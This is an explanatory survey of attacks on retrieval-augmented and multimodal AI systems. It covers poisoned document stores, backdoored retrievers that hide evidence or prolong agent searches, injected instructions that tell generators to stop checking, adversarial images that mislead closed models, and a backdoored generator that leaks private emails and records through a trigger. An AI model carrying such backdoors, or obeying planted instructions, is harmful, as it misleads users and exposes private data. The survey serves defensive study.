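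Attack success is also an incomplete measure of a defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some attacks but led models to give the attacker's answer in other cases where they had not done so without the defence. The ranking of defences changed with the evaluation criteria. A builder choosing from the table above therefore needs to know what each defence does to answers that were already correct.

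### From planted documents to tampered retrievers

Zou, Geng and colleagues set the pattern for attacking a generator through the documents it retrieves with PoisonedRAG in 2024, which planted five false texts per question and reached 97% success on Natural Questions. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that influential tests of this kind also retrieved only five texts. The planted texts could fill the whole context, so the tests showed little about how a model weighs conflicting evidence.

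Later in 2024, *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues) described an attack that needed only one planted document and no tampering with software. The researchers used the public weights of open models to prepare a text that an unmodified retriever would select only when a question contained a chosen word or name. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose weights they could not see.

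*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) moved the attack into the retriever. The attacker publishes a retriever with a backdoor that links certain triggers to planted texts. Some triggers are ordinary phrases that a user might type innocently. Dai and colleagues later tested this method on Natural Questions, where its best version succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 94% for DisarmRAG. When TrojanRAG had to retrieve both an instruction and false passages, it retrieved only the false passages. It also left clearer signs of tampering, as the share of relevant documents found fell by at least 7 percentage points on both HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

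*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, October 2024) describes an attack in which the victim unknowingly tampers with the retriever. The attacker supplies a training dataset and a document collection that contains one malicious document. The victim then fine-tunes an untampered retriever on the dataset, which trains it to associate a whole topic, such as nutrition, with that document.

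For nutrition questions on a medical collection, the malicious document ranked first 14% of the time when the attacker only planted it, and 97% of the time after the poisoned fine-tuning. The victim would see nothing wrong, because the share of ordinary questions with a relevant top result rose from 48% to 52%, just as it did after fine-tuning on clean data.

Clop and Teglia show that a tampered retriever can be used to make the generator insert a link or advertise a service, as well as to spread false facts. They tested only small open models, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The attack depends on the generator following the planted instruction as well as on the document being retrieved. When the topic was Alzheimer's disease and the retriever returned ten documents from the medical collection, Vicuna followed the instruction 17% of the time and Llama-3 followed it 95% of the time.

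Research still concentrates on planted documents. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 cover attacks that begin with planted content, and only five cover attacks that begin with retrieval itself.

### How far the results carry

DisarmRAG's success rates apply only after the victim has installed the tampered checkpoint, the planted texts have entered the document store, and somebody has asked a targeted question. They are therefore not estimates of real-world risk. If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance of being met, a 94% success rate would mean about a 0.09% chance of a successful attack on any one company. The one-in-ten odds are invented for illustration, and one upload can reach many companies.

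A developer could plausibly install a tampered retriever. Two unofficial versions of the encoder bge-m3 for Spanish legal texts had more than 75,000 downloads each, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect tampering that changed only a model's parameters. How easily an attacker can add documents to the collection varies much more between products. A pipeline that indexes web pages or suppliers' files is exposed, while a shop that writes all its own documents is much less exposed. Some retriever attacks need no added documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) demonstrates a retriever that misdirects a search agent using only documents already in the collection.

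The age of the components is another limit. Contriever dates from 2021, but newer retrievers have also been tested. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, edited bge-m3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent encoder from Alibaba, to favor malicious passages for 100 questions at once. The average number of malicious passages in the top five rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions and from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO. This suggests that neither newer encoders nor more targets would stop an attacker from controlling the ranking. However, these results measure only retrieval, not what a closed model would do with the passages.

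The closed models in DisarmRAG are old as well. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Tests on newer closed models have used planted documents with an honest retriever, and their results vary widely:

- *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. Success was 46.7% on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on the open-weight Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the difference between the two closed models amounts to two cases.
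- Korn planted one document per question for pipelines built on GPT-5-mini. Success was 81.9% in a simple pipeline, and 24.4% in one where the model could use code to search and cross-check a larger body of text. Both answered about 92% of questions correctly without the attack.

These results give little reason to think that newer models avoid the problem. In *Semantic Chameleon*, GPT-5.3 was about as easy to mislead as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at 47% to 53%, though it committed fewer safety violations. In *DenialRAG* (2026), Zhurekbay, Liu and Li tried five single-document attacks on eight models and found that the most effective attack differed between models. A model that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to another. Korn's comparison suggests that pipeline design can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. A design that reads many documents may also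 depend less on their ranking, and so suffer less from a tampered retriever, but Korn did not test one.

None of these three studies tested a current closed model with an attacker-controlled retriever that delivers an instruction to stop checking. Newer models may be better at ignoring commands in retrieved text, which would weaken DisarmRAG's main advantage over ordinary corpus poisoning. Even then, the attacker could fill the context with false passages, and if the questions were about a company's private documents, the model might have no knowledge of its own to correct them.

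## A tampered retriever steering a search agent

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, published in September 2026, Xu and colleagues describe an attack that needs only a tampered retriever, whereas DisarmRAG also needed planted documents. The retriever, supplied by the attacker, returns only genuine documents, and nobody alters the model that reads them. The attack targets a search agent, and a retriever has more influence over a search agent than over a pipeline that searches once.

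### How a search agent uses its results

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open search agents, describes agentic search as a language model using search tools in a loop. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers.

Suppose the shop gives its assistant this ability, and a customer asks about returning a broken laptop. The agent might first search for "faulty laptop returns". If it finds a returns policy that refers to the warranty terms, it can look those up before answering. If it finds only the canteen menu, it might reword the query, give up or answer without evidence. The retriever's results therefore affect what the agent searches for next and when it stops.

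Let Q be the customer's question and h the history of what the agent has written and read. In round *t*, the agent writes a query q, the retriever returns a set of documents D, and both join the history:

qₜ = agent(Q, hₜ₋₁)

Dₜ = retriever(Q, qₜ)

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (qₜ, Dₜ)

Bad documents in one round can lead to a bad query in the next. Xu and colleagues took their design from *Agentic-R*, a retriever-training method by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026). In this design, the retriever receives the customer's question along with each query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round, however the agent words its searches.

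Searching more does not make up for a poor retriever. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 830 questions and found that they almost never answered correctly without retrieving the right documents. When the agents disagreed on a question, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average.

### An attack without planted text

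In *Backdoor in the Loop*, the attacker publishes a retriever with a backdoor, and the victim downloads it and uses it to index their own documents. The attacker can change the retriever's parameters freely and practise on another search agent, but cannot see or change the victim's agent, or add, edit or delete any document.

The attacker needs some knowledge of the collection. The experiments used Wikipedia, which anyone can read. Xu and colleagues give the example of a company that indexes public scientific papers or official technical documentation, which an attacker could copy but not modify. A private document store would be harder to attack, and they did not test one.

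Unlike DisarmRAG, this attack plants no texts that a filter could look for. It changes only which documents the retriever selects.

Xu and colleagues tested two open retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The search agent, a version of Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received three documents per search. The experiments included no closed model.

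### Hiding the evidence

One version of the backdoor pushes barely relevant documents above those that support the answer. Xu and colleagues measured the damage with F1, a standard score for short answers that gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of words in the agent's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the agent gave. Then

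F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For one HotpotQA question, the reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". An agent that replied "Best Goalkeeper" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 would be 0.8. A reply that shared no words with the reference answer would score 0. The table shows average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with ranges across three triggers.

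| Question set | Retriever | Original retriever | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 55.5 | 54.0–55.9 | 25.0–26.2 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1–52.9 | 24.7–26.6 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 72.2 | 71.2–72.4 | 46.7–52.4 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0–71.1 | 46.8–52.2 |

The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without it, the tampered retrievers scored within 1.92 points of the originals, and the largest difference was in the tampered retriever's favor. A builder who compared the two on ordinary questions would have no reason to reject the tampered one and might prefer it.

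Scores fell more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, probably because HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. They never fell to zero because an agent can still answer from memory or find the evidence in a later round.

Some of the triggers were common words, so users could set off the backdoor by accident. From each question set, Xu and colleagues took 90 unmodified questions that already contained one of these words. F1 on those questions was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the tampered retriever than with the original. A common trigger harms more people, but the additional wrong answers also make the attack easier for the victim to notice.

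### Repeating one document

Another version of the backdoor makes the retriever keep returning a document the attacker has chosen. The researchers used the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which was unrelated to the questions. For 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results in every round, no matter how the agent changed its query. It ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds.

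F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched about one extra time per question. In one case, the agent answered a question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the cathedral article. The researchers chose such cases as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often an answer came from the repeated document.

The tampered retrievers also returned the article for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. A builder who logged the documents retrieved for unrelated questions might notice the cathedral article appearing for about one in fifty of them. The researchers did not test this check, and a document relevant to more questions would stand out less.

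### Prolonging the search

The attacker can also choose documents that make the agent less likely to stop searching. In the strongest of three versions of the attack, the trigger raised the number of searches by 78% to 88%, the amount of text in the agent's context by 81% to 87%, and the time to finish by 80% to 126%. It also lowered the F1 score of the agent's answers by 24 to 29 points.

These percentages start from a low base. The attack raised the agent's searches per question from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The agent used more resources, but at most 6 of every 1,000 questions overran its context limit. The timings come from a server that handled many questions at once, so a single user's wait might grow by a different proportion.

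### Attempts to clean or detect the retriever

A builder who suspects a retriever could try to train the backdoor out of it. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 27,500 clean training examples and tried three methods on a tampered E5:

- Further training on clean examples left triggered F1 on HotpotQA at 25.5, compared with 25.6 before.
- Removing the 30% of weights closest to zero and then retraining also left it at 25.5.
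- A purification method that other researchers had designed for image tasks, adapted here for retrieval, left it at 27.5 or lower. The tampered retriever in that test had started at 28.1.

Longer training did not reliably help. The tests covered one retriever and one trigger, and they do not show whether purification works on language-model agents. The researchers leave an effective version of the image method for retrieval to future work. If a trustworthy original of the retriever is available, replacing the suspect copy is simpler than repairing it.

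Detection worked better at first. The researchers tested seven detectors meant to separate questions that contain the trigger from those that don't. They measured each one by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered question higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, so the distance from 50%, at most 50 points, shows how well a detector separates the two groups. Against the retriever that hides evidence, five detectors were 38 to 47 points from 50%, and the other two were 11 and 21 points away.

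A detector with good separation can still raise many false alarms, because triggered questions are rare. They made up 30 of the 1,000 questions in this test, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the other 970 would raise about 49 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. Xu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can weaken the signals these detectors rely on without disabling the backdoor, so a low detector score doesn't prove that a retriever is clean.

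### Closed agents without their evidence

No published test has run a closed agent with a retriever that has this backdoor. The closest evidence comes from *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), in which unmodified agents searched a Wikipedia index after the supporting articles had been deleted. The test had no attacker, but the agents faced a similar problem because each search returned ordinary documents that did not contain the answer. The table gives results for 300 HotpotQA questions.

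| Agent | Type | Correct with evidence | Correct without | Wrong without | Declined without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Open-weight | 40.3% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 54.0% | 9.3% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 57.0% | 28.3% | 47.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58.3% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 2.0% |

In the remaining cases, the agent gave no final answer. Like the agent in *Backdoor in the Loop*, Search-R1 builds on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so it is the most similar of the agents here. The closed agents did better, but each still answered about half the questions incorrectly. The scoring was strict and may have counted some correct answers as wrong.

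Opus 5.5 lost only 17 percentage points, because it could answer many of the questions without retrieval. It would not have that advantage with private documents. Opus 5.5 also rarely said that the evidence was missing. When the researchers told the agents to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence, Opus 5.5 did so 20% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 did so 17% of the time.

Agents cannot always fall back on knowledge from training when a search fails, either. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six open-weight agents much larger than the one Xu and colleagues used. With no search tool, they answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With a search tool whose index lacked the evidence, they answered only 6.2%. A larger model is therefore not a dependable defence against a retriever that hides evidence.

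Other closed agents reacted more cautiously. In *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), every search returned one irrelevant document written by a model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 44% of the time and was wrong 25% of the time at its low reasoning setting. It was wrong only 5% of the time at its high setting, but it reached the limit of 100 searches on 70% of questions, up from 32% with good documents. Search-R1 was wrong 79% of the time.

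When a tampered retriever hides evidence, a closed agent that keeps searching may avoid a wrong answer but run up a large bill for its owner. That bill could be far higher than the cost of the two extra searches that Xu and colleagues measured. A limit on searches would cap the bill, but the customer would still go without an answer.

### Other search tools

Many search tools receive only the agent's query, not the customer's original question, so the trigger would reach the retriever only if the agent repeated it. An agent that rewrites questions heavily might drop a rare trigger but keep a common word. Xu and colleagues did not test this setup, so their near-perfect rates for repeating a document may not apply to it.

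Some search tools have no learned retriever to tamper with. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tested closed agents with one such tool, the word-matching method BM25, on *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025). This benchmark pairs hard research questions with a fixed document collection. With BM25, GPT-5 answered 74.6% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. An earlier GPT-5 agent with an open neural retriever scored 73.0%. For this kind of work, a builder may be able to avoid the risk of a backdoored retriever without losing accuracy, although the two GPT-5 agents differed in more than their retriever.

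The Pi-Serini agents could also browse up to 1,000 ranked results for a query, whereas the agent in *Backdoor in the Loop* saw three. If a tampered retriever pushed a document down to tenth place, the Pi-Serini agents could still reach it, but the other agent would not see it. It is not known whether an agent would look that far down when the first results seem useless.

### What an agent could check for itself

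An agent that checks whether each document is true would pass everything the tampered retriever returns, but true documents can still mislead. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) selected and arranged truthful information into social media posts that hinted at rumours. Closed models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time on average, and open-weight models 70.3%. The researchers had a model write the posts and used no retriever, so the result concerns the weakness of fact-checking, not this backdoor.

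Instructions to verify results help more when a document is false than when the evidence is missing. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced facts in search results with plausible false ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading closed models repeated the false fact about half the time. Verification instructions reduced such errors among the 14 models in the main study. When the evidence is missing, the agent has no false claim to compare with its own knowledge, so it has to notice that none of the documents answers the question.

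The agent can see irrelevant results or a cathedral article that tops every search, so a capable agent could become suspicious and try another tool. But agents seldom recheck a lookup. In a chemistry task in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), models repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718 cases. They used a wrong value from a lookup in 681 of 702 cases, but used a wrong molecule from a search in only 10% to 21% of cases. They often avoided the faulty search result by passing the molecule's name straight to the next tool, apparently without noticing the error. A second, independent route to the documents may therefore protect an agent that never suspects its retriever, as long as the agent uses that route routinely.

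## Public image encoders used against closed multimodal models

An attacker can use an open image encoder as a surrogate for a closed model to make small changes to a photo's pixels, then send the photo to a product built on the closed model. The photo should look normal to a person, but the model may describe something else. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with a retriever or any other component, and the victim's pipeline doesn't have to contain any open components.

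The targets are multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Suppose the shop's assistant lets customers send photos of faulty goods. A customer with an undamaged laptop might send a photo that the closed model describes as showing a cracked screen.

### Why a change can carry over

In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting module converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. The language model does not receive the pixels, so it depends on the encoder for everything it can report about the picture. The encoder is usually a small part of the whole, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models tested in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026).

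CLIP, the best-known open encoder, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each image near text that describes it. Other developers use different datasets and designs, but many of their encoders learn a similar task from similar material. They rely on some of the same visual patterns, including faint ones that people don't notice. A change to an image that disturbs those patterns for one encoder may therefore disturb them for another, an effect researchers call transfer.

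A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how such an attack can succeed or fail. Suppose two encoders both place intact laptops at (1, 0) and cracked ones at (0, 1). The attacker alters a photo of an intact laptop until the open encoder places it at (0.28, 0.96), where its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the cracked laptops and 0.28 with the intact ones. The same changes have a smaller effect on the closed model's encoder. If it places the photo at (0.6, 0.8), the photo is still closer to the cracked laptops, and the attack transfers. At (0.8, 0.6), the photo would be closer to the intact laptops, and the attack would fail. Real encoders don't share coordinates like this, but they can place the same pictures close together.

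*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides transfer into two steps, either of which can fail. The altered image has to mislead the target's encoder, and the resulting vectors then have to change what the language model writes. The paper compares the fifth of an image that CLIP treated as most important with the fifth that LLaVA, an open multimodal model built on CLIP, relied on when writing. The shared area was 11% of the combined area. Two random selections of the same size would overlap about as much, since they would share about 4% of the image and together cover about 36%.

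### From open targets to closed ones

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (March 2024) tested whether attackers could use an open foundation model, meaning a general-purpose one, against the systems built on it. They used CLIP encoders to make attack images and tried them on more than 20 open models. On these images, object detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance for kinds of object they had seen in training and 14% for kinds they had not.

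The effect on visual question answering was weaker, with models keeping about 67% of their normal accuracy. LLaVA's score fell from 54.1% to 37.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models learn to guess partly from the wording of the question, so they depend less on the image. The study also supports the idea that similar training explains transfer, because encoders trained only to classify images were much worse surrogates than CLIP encoders of the same design.

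Hu and colleagues tested no closed models, but later work did, and the attacks improved quickly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) compared a new attack with seven earlier ones on six closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the earlier attacks, both from 2025, succeeded less than 1% of the time. MPCAttack, a 2026 method and the strongest of the seven, had an average success rate of 58.9%, compared with 75.0% for the new attack.

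Success rates go out of date as models change. The 2025 paper on M-Attack, another of the seven, reports in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, M-Attack averaged 34.8%. The two papers may have scored success differently, but an attack described in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also did worse on a newer model, succeeding 72.8% of the time on GPT-4.1-Nano and 34.6% on GPT-5-Nano. The models in that test had to say whether an image and a caption matched. The attack altered both, so some models may have reacted to the changed words instead of the image.

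### Results on five newer closed models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried their attack on five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each model, they used 1,000 pairs of photos, each with a source photo and a randomly chosen target photo. The aim was to make the model describe the source as if it were the target. They prepared the altered images using five open models, three of which were versions of CLIP.

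Each color value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255. The attack could change each value by at most 16, or about 6% of the range. This limit is fairly generous, twice the one Zhang and colleagues used.

To score an attempt, the researchers asked the closed model for a short description of the altured photo and another of the target photo. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

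| Closed model | MPCAttack | New attack | Average similarity, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.65 |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.54 |

The new attack's success rate was on average 21.5 percentage points higher than MPCAttack's. Most of the gain came from the OpenAI models, where the success rate roughly doubled. The gain was smaller on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash because MPCAttack already worked about 70% of the time on them.

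A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a description with the right main subject can pass even if many details are wrong. But unrelated descriptions don't seem to pass. The weakest earlier attack, scored the same way, succeeded on at most 0.2% of pairs for any of the six older closed models.

Jia and colleagues chose some of their settings by checking results on those six models, using 100 pairs for each. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time in these small tests, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. They did not use the five newer models for tuning, so the 66.7% result on them is a better guide to how the attack performs on a model the attacker has never tried.

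The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were misled less often than their older ones, but Google's newer model was misled more often. The rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on the GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. It rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. All three companies have released newer models since August.

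*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026), by a separate group, reports success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models beforehand. With a limited number of queries to the target, the best rate was 97%. Both figures are the highest in the study, so they are not comparable with an average such as 66.7%.

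### What success means for a user

In the tests by Jia and colleagues, a successful attack produced a wrong description of at most 25 words. The models had no tools, and nothing happened as a result of the description. In the DisarmRAG prompt injection, by contrast, the closed model followed an injected instruction. A person who can see the photo would probably notice the error. The danger is greater when nobody looks at the photo, or when the user is blind and relies on the description.

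The harm from an altered image depends on what the next component in the pipeline does with the model's description of it. If the shop's assistant passes the customer's photo and the description to an employee, the employee can compare them. But if software approves a refund whenever the description mentions a cracked screen, an altered photo can cost the shop money. None of the studies discussed here tested a closed agent that acted on the images it received, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an altered image would lead to a harmful action.

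Success rates also depend on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong description. Zini and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the encoders of four open models. The attack produced the chosen description at rates ranging from about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47%, but it produced some wrong description at least 93% of the time on every model. In one example, a model described a photo of a military tank as "an ambulance".

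Zhang and colleagues counted any wrong description as a success. In their strongest tests on closed models, the success rates were 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. These rates are not directly comparable to the similar ones from Jia and colleagues, who set a harder goal but allowed larger changes to the image.

As in 2024, answers to specific questions were harder to disrupt than descriptions. A weaker version of the attack, prepared on a single encoder, raised the failure rate on questions about text in images from 19.4% to 43.0% for GPT-4o and from 17.2% to 38.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models still succeeded on more than half of the questions, and many of the failures would have happened without the attack.

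A wrong answer can be serious when a model reads medical images. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses. It chose wrongly for 61. In one case its diagnosis changed from "lung opacity" to COVID-19, and it stated high confidence and described findings to match. The case study gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so it is unclear how many of the 61 errors the attack caused. The attacker would also need a way to alter the images before the model received them, for example by breaking into a hospital's image store.

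### Whether the encoders have to match

An attacker who knows that the target uses CLIP can prepare images on the same encoder. To test how much this helps, Zhang and colleagues prepared images on one version of CLIP and tried them on six open models.

| Open model | Image encoder | Success for any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Same version of CLIP | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | Same version of CLIP | 55.4% |
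| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own design | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% |

The attack misled the two models with the matching encoder most often, but its success rates on them differed by 44 percentage points, so the rest of the model also affects how well the attack works. The attack also worked between 33% and 41% of the time on the models with a different encoder.

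Attacks don't always transfer between models with a shared origin. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, studied CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector that other researchers had built by training CLIP further. Attack images prepared on CLIP almost completely defeated CLIP's own image search, but lowered the detector's score by only about 15%. Images prepared on the detector reduced its score to zero, but lowered CLIP's search score by only 9%. Further training had evidently changed which details the encoder relied on. Hu and colleagues found a few cases in which a surrogate with a different design from the target did more damage than one with the same design. A matching surrogate improves the attacker's chances, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

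OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose which image encoders their closed models use, so outsiders can't tell why the attack by Jia and colleagues worked more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on the GPT-5.6 models. Google's encoder might be more like CLIP, or OpenAI might resize images differently, train its models to resist altered images, or screen images first. The attack's high success rates on closed models do not prove that those models contain CLIP, because the researchers prepared their images on several open models at once so that the images would also work on unfamiliar encoders.

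Keeping the encoder secret probably gives some protection, since the attacker cannot work on an exact copy. But attacks made without any knowledge of the encoder succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, which suggests that this protection is limited. Secrecy also prevents customers from judging their own exposure. For instance, a shop that uses a CLIP-based model to check the closed model's descriptions cannot know whether the same altered photo would mislead both.

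### Encoders trained to resist altered images

Adversarial training can make an encoder more robust by including deliberately altered images in the training data, so that the encoder learns to handle them like the originals. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA around several encoders trained this way. They attacked each version with full access to its parameters, changing each color value in the images by at most 8.

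The table compares four versions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question score is the percentage of correct answers. Both scores are averages over several test sets.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, normal images | Captions, attacked | Questions, normal images | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
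| FARE, an earlier robust encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, a newer robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the rest of the model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With standard CLIP, the model lost almost all of its performance under attack. Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L lowered scores on unattacked images by only about 4 points for captions and 3 for questions, and the model kept around half of its question accuracy under attack, although an attacker could still cause many errors. When the limit on image changes was halved, question accuracy was 43.0%. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, accuracy under the stronger attack was 23.0%, compared with 0% for standard CLIP.

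FARE reduced accuracy more and gave less protection. Its designers kept its vectors close to CLIP's so that builders could insert it into existing models, and Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits how robust it can become. AdvXLCLIP-L, which had no such restriction, learned from altered images paired with text on a very large scale, but the researchers had to train the rest of LLaVA to work with it.

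The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a version of LLaVA with standard CLIP, its caption score on normal images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still failed almost completely under attack.

These results come from open models with about 7 billion parameters. The attacker's full access makes the test harsher than a transfer attack, so robust encoders might do better against images prepared on a surrogate. No published study compares a closed model with and without a robust encoder. Only the provider could switch encoders, and a customer would not necessarily know.

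Customers can filter images before sending them to a closed model. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on the six older closed models, with 100 pairs for each model. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. Smoothing each pixel over its neighbours lowered it to 60.5%, and the best filter, a learned method called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%. The researchers report only attack success for these filters, so it is unclear how much the filters would worsen descriptions of ordinary photos.

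Adding random noise to each image may work better. Malik and colleagues found that it raised standard CLIP's scores under attack from near zero to levels similar to the robust encoders', with little loss on normal images. The improvement held even when the attacker prepared for such noise. The researchers warn that it would not hold against an attacker with full access who adapted to the defence, and they tested the defence only on open models.

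## A tampered generator that leaks private documents

In a RAG pipeline, the generator reads every document the retriever selects, and those documents often contain details the answer doesn't need. A tampered generator can pass those details to an attacker. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in October with small open-weight generators.

One example uses a collection of company emails. A user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the retriever finds an email about it that also contains email addresses, a street address and phone numbers. The tampered generator normally replies with only the dates. When the question includes the trigger, the generator writes out the email in a disguised form from which the attacker can recover most of the text, including the contact details.

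In this attack, a tampered open generator leaks data it receives from components that the victim has good reason to trust, whether those are open or closed. The attack does not subvert a closed model. A company might well run an open generator on its own server for its most confidential documents, to keep them private.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker trains a generator for a field such as medicine and publishes it or supplies it to a customer who ordered a custom model. The victim connects it to their own retriever and documents, which the attacker knows nothing about and cannot change. Later, the attacker sends the finished product questions containing the trigger, with the same access as any other user.

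Unlike the attacker in DisarmRAG, this one plants no texts and asks the questions personally, but needs access to the product to do so.

The tampered part can be smaller than a whole model. Chen and colleagues trained the backdoor with LoRA, a method that can store changes to a model in a small separate file called an adapter. Developers also publish adapters for RAG, so a company that gets its model from a reliable source still has to check where any adapter came from.

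The victim's retriever works normally throughout. Adding the trigger left the three retrieved documents unchanged for 80.5% to 86.4% of questions, depending on the collection, so a log of the retriever's results would show little sign of the attack.

### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested three generators with about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-3B. The documents were conversations between patients and doctors, emails from the energy company Enron, and Python code. For comparison, the researchers also tested ordinary prompt injection and two older backdoors that Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*. One backdoor makes the generator copy the retrieved documents word for word, and the other makes it paraphrase them.

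An attack succeeded if the text the attacker ended up with scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the retrieved documents. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual formula is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The table gives success rates, with ranges across the three generators.

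| Documents | Unmodified generator | Prompt injection | Word-for-word backdoor | Paraphrasing backdoor | RAGLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0–1% | 3–10% | 94–100% | 60–77% | 91–100% |
| Email | 0% | 32–58% | 63–72% | 34–59% | 58–73% |
| Code | 40–44% | 52–67% | 87–97% | 10–29% | 86–88% |

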